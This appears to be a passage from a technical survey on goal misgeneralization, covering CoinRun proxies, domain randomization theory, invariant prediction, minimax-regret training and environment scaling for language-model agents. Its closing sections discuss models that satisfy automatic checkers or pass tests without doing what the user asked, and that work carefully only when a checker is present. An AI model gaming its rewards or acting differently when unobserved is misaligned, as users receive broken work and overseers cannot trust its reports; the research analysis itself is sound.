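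In the linear model, pooled training would have done much worse. Suppose 2% of the data come from the moved-coin environment and the two classes have opposite means. A least-squares classifier then gives z₂ 89% as much weight as z₁ and is only 53% accurate when the coin has moved, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses z₁ alone.

The difference probably arises because the coin in the model is a noisy feature, so the classifier gains accuracy by also using the end of the level. In the game, the coin is plainly visible, and an agent that heads for it can earn the full reward in both kinds of level. Once a few levels contradict the proxy, keeping it therefore brings no extra reward, although ordinary training only weakly discourages it when those levels are rare.

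### Which proxies the randomization reaches

The usual way to vary an agent's training is domain randomization, which randomly changes the simulator's settings between episodes so that the real world will look like one more variation. For example, one project that trained a robot hand in simulation randomized friction and the appearance of objects. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) considers only randomizations that change how the simulator renders a state and leave the physics and the goal's location unchanged.

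Extensive randomization can still miss a proxy. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presents Procgen, a suite of 16 games, including CoinRun, designed for high diversity. The suite's generators vary the layout, the artwork, and the location and timing of objects, but the coin in CoinRun was always on the right. It was also on the right in the test levels of the original CoinRun paper, so a test score of 98% did not reveal the problem.

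Even "the end of the level" turned out to be more than one proxy, because the agents could have learned either to move right or to seek out the wall at the end. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, so a designer who had thought of only one could have missed the other.

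Moving the coin breaks its link with both proxies, because it changes the coin's position relative to everything else in the level, but it does not separate the coin's own features from each other. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed a yellow diagonal line at random in a maze and rewarded the agent for reaching it. Position could not serve as a proxy, but colour and shape still coincided, so the training data were consistent with either one as the intended goal. When the trained agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

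How far a target has to move is hard to predict. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a CoinRun replication in which spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. But in a maze with cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a proxy until the region containing the cheese was quite large. The linear theory does not predict this difference, since with unlimited data any shift in the class mean is enough.

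*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by training further, without reward, in levels where the coin had been moved. This requires access to the new environment before deployment, so it is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalization.

### Thousands of levels can be one environment

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how many CoinRun levels an agent must train on before it can solve unseen ones. The table shows the share of unseen levels that each of two networks solved.

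| Training levels | Three-layer network | Deeper network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% |

Across Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) say in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that results like these show standard methods need many thousands of environments.

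Under the guarantees examined so far, these CoinRun levels are samples from one environment, because a single generator produces all of them and they share one joint distribution. E therefore stays at 1 even if an agent trains on unlimited levels. The table measures the effect of more data within an environment, and the theorems already assume that this data is unlimited.

We could instead count CoinRun's difficulty settings as environments, which would give at most three. The settings change the number and size of a level's sections and the frequency of obstacles, but the coin is on the right in all three.

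The guarantees for randomly sampled environments can also be read with each level as an environment and the generator as the source. They then imply success in most new levels from the same generator, which matches the high scores in the table. They do not cover levels with a moved coin, because a generator that always puts the coin on the right never produces one.

### A guarantee for domain randomization

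Domain randomization has a theory of its own. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, model a simulator as a set of M possible worlds, one of which is the real one. In each training episode the agent acts in a randomly chosen world without knowing which. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward, and this policy may use its memory of the episode so far. Over H steps in the real world, it earns less than the best possible policy by at most an amount of order

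D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D bounds the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√H. Memory makes this possible, because a robot that feels an object slip can infer that friction is low and tighten its grip.

Adding environments loosens the bound here, whereas it helps in the invariance theorems. Doubling their number, M, nearly triples the bound, because the agent has more candidate worlds to tell apart and each one counts for less in the average. A lower bound of order √(DMH) shows that some growth with M is unavoidable. If every two worlds differ by at least δ somewhere in their dynamics, another bound grows only logarithmically with H, but it contains 1/δ⁴, so halving δ multiplies it by at least 16.

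The theorem assumes that the real world is in the simulator's set. This assumption fails if the real world breaks a proxy that the designer never randomized. With continuous settings, the bound is also divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world. If each of 20 settings must fall within a particular tenth of its range, that probability is 10⁻²⁰. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes the same objection and concludes that the designer needs strong prior knowledge of the real system. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies fitting the distribution of settings to existing data from the real system, but a learner in domain generalization has no such data.

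The bound on D also excludes irreversible mistakes, since the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. In CoinRun, hitting an obstacle ends the level. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. Langosco and colleagues' agents also lacked the memory that the theorem relies on.

### When the policy changes the data

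ISR-Mean requires the invariant features to keep the same distribution given the label. A fixed set of photographs can meet this requirement, but an agent's policy influences what data it collects, and Langosco and colleagues point out that every policy update shifts the training distribution.

Suppose half of all levels are short and half are long, and the label is whether the agent reached the coin. Early in training, the agent solves 80% of the short levels and 20% of the long ones, so long levels make up 20% of its successes. Later it solves 95% and 90%, and their share rises to 49%. The distribution of level length given success has changed, even though the generator has not. Comparing early data from one level type with late data from another would make this change look like a difference between the level types.

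Collecting all the data with a frozen policy would prevent this drift over time but not differences between level types. A policy that goes right reaches a moved coin only when the coin is on its path. Its successes in moved-coin levels would therefore be mostly easy ones, and features such as the coin's height above the ground would be distributed differently there.

IRM's weaker condition holds for the immediate reward because touching the coin earns the same amount in every level under any policy. But agents learn to maximize their return, the sum of future rewards, and the return from a given position depends on the actions the policy takes next.

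### Using the environment labels

A simulator can record which setting produced each episode, so environment labels require no extra annotation. Domain randomization does not use these labels and maximizes the average reward over all episodes, which makes it the counterpart of ERM. The guarantees for ISR and iterative feature matching do not apply to it.

Zhang and colleagues do use the labels. They study block Markov decision processes, families of environments that share hidden states, dynamics and rewards but differ in how a state appears to the agent. For instance, someone may move a robot's camera without changing the room. They also assume each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable.

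They prove that the variables that directly or indirectly influence the reward form a representation that is valid in every environment. Indirect influences, which act through later steps, matter because the agent has to predict its return. In the benchmark game CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. If the interventions meet further conditions, an existing method called invariant causal prediction can find these variables from labelled data. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and this version handles only linear relationships.

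In a linear test with three variables, three training environments were enough to identify the two relevant variables. A predictor that used only those two had no generalization error under new interventions on the third, while least squares on all three could have arbitrarily large error.

For images and other complex inputs, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to produce features that do not reveal which environment the input came from. In one experiment, they added copies of the state variables multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other, then tested with a multiplier of 3. Performance fell much less than with pooled training or IRM. This is a favourable test, because the multiplier changes all the copies at once. The method also predicted a running robot's movements better than pooled training did, using images from two training environments with different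 background colours. Zhang and colleagues found IRM very hard to tune in that experiment.

However, removing features would not fully solve the CoinRun problem. An agent needs information about the walls and its own position to reach the coin, so those variables affect the return and belong in the representation. The agent's error is in how it uses them. Correcting it requires training levels in which heading for the wall earns less than heading for the coin.

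### Searching for levels where the proxy fails

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how often training must include levels where pursuing a proxy goal lowers the return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy can lower the return by more than C in a share α of training levels and does not lower it in the rest. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most α on average, so training that accepts any policy within ε of the best one may accept it if α is at most ε. If a share β of deployment levels are of the first kind, the policy can lose more than βC on average in deployment.

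For example, with α = 1%, ε = 2%, C = 0.5 and β = 1, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that training will produce it.

They instead minimize the agent's largest regret, where regret is the gap between its return in a level and the best return possible there. During training, an adversary looks for levels where the regret is high. If the agent always runs to the corner of a maze, the adversary will favour mazes in which the cheese is somewhere else. Dwork and colleagues' learner similarly minimizes its highest training error, but regret accounts for some levels being harder than others.

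Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its expected return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution of levels from the same space. If the policy can see the whole level, it can in principle have zero regret in every level, so a policy within ε of the minimum has regret of at most ε in each one. The theorem does not depend on the number of level types or the value of α.

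They tested both approaches in three grid-world games, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels contradicted it in two games, and about 1% in the third. In the game where the cheese is usually in a corner, all regret-based methods succeeded at α = 1%. The most advanced one, which edits levels and uses the best possible return for each, succeeded in all three games at every positive α tested.

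The best possible return is not normally known. When the same method had to estimate that return from experience, it did worse than domain randomization in a game about collecting keys and opening chests. High returns were rare in the levels that mattered, so the method probably underestimated the best return there.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a regret-based adversary can also stop an agent's learning too early. Once the agent reaches the lowest achievable regret bound, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent cannot improve, even if it could still improve on others. They propose a refinement that continues learning in those other levels.

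### What a designer can do that a hospital cannot

Designed environments have an advantage over observational data because the designer can intervene at will. A generator can produce the same level twice with only the coin moved, so comparing the two versions isolates that change. Such a pair comes close to the single-node interventions that the causal theorems require.

A designer can make the assumptions about spurious shifts true by construction for every factor they name. Suppose a simulator has 100 irrelevant settings, each controlling one spurious feature. Drawing a new variance for each feature in each of two level types changes the variance in all 100 directions with probability one, as ISR-Cov requires. Drawing new means in 101 level types puts the means in general position, as ISR-Mean requires. The designer can also make the differences large, label every episode and generate far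 more data than any hospital could supply. The methods would still need features that depend roughly linearly on the settings, and the policy's effect on the data would still be a problem.

Designers may not even need to name the proxies. In a further experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, none of the original levels contradicted the proxy, but the adversary could edit levels to create some that did, and this was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. A designer who lets the coin appear anywhere has included the necessary levels without thinking of "go right". But someone still has to choose the space of possible levels, and if every line in that space is yellow, no search within it can separate colour from shape.

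### Environments for language-model agents

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have begun to scale up the number of training environments. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each with a problem template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. The tasks include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. They set aside 50 environments at random and trained models on collections of up to 256 of the others. Larger collections consistently improved performance on the 50 unseen environments.

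They then trained a small reasoning model on all 400. It gained an average of 3.37 percentage points across six benchmarks, compared with 0.49 points from continuing its original training with more than three times as much compute.

Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments led to better results on out-of-domain mathematics benchmarks than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, but the two sets differ in the source of the problems as well as the number of environments. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that skills transfer between text games and other tasks. But *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that training on one domain often lowers success in others. *Scalable Environments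 Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that agents trained in a few fixed environments often collapse when the rules change.

Zeng and colleagues' test is closest to the setting of randomly sampled environments, because it draws its training and test environments at random from one suite. The test does not show that the models discard spurious features. The data also violate the assumption of fixed distributions, because each environment makes its problems harder once the model solves 90% of the current hardest ones.

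The environments also differ in many respects at once, rather than in one controlled respect at a time. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five environments: a shopping site, a search-based question task, a simulated household, a grid world and a Minecraft crafting game. These differ in nearly everything, which may expose many proxies at once but makes it hard to tell which ones. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes diversity as broad and non-redundant coverage of tasks, states, tools and wording. Non-redundancy loosely resembles general position, but the list does not include how the environment scores the agent.

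Automatic scoring may be the feature that varies least. Zeng and colleagues include a checker in their definition of an environment, so in all 400 environments a program judges the output and determines the reward. The checkers differ in how they judge it. For example, one compares the answer with the output of a sorting program, and another tests it against the rules of Sudoku. A loophole in one checker would therefore usually fail in the other environments, though a model that recognized which environment it was in could still use the loophole where it works.

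If the checkers are accurate, satisfying the checker and doing the task well earn the same reward in all 400 environments. The linear theory then suggests that adding more environments of this kind cannot distinguish the two, just as more ordinary CoinRun levels cannot distinguish going to the coin from going to the right-hand end. Nor could it distinguish a model that always works carefully from one that does so only when a checker is present. This is an inference from how the environments are built, and none of the studies above tests it.

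The problem would also be harder to fix than in CoinRun, where moving the coin works because the reward moves with it. A program that passes its tests without doing what the user asked still earns the reward, so adding more such cases would teach the model to satisfy the tests. To distinguish passing the tests from doing what the user asked, the reward would have to come from another source, such as a human judge or a more thorough checker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in the levels where the proxy fails, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases.
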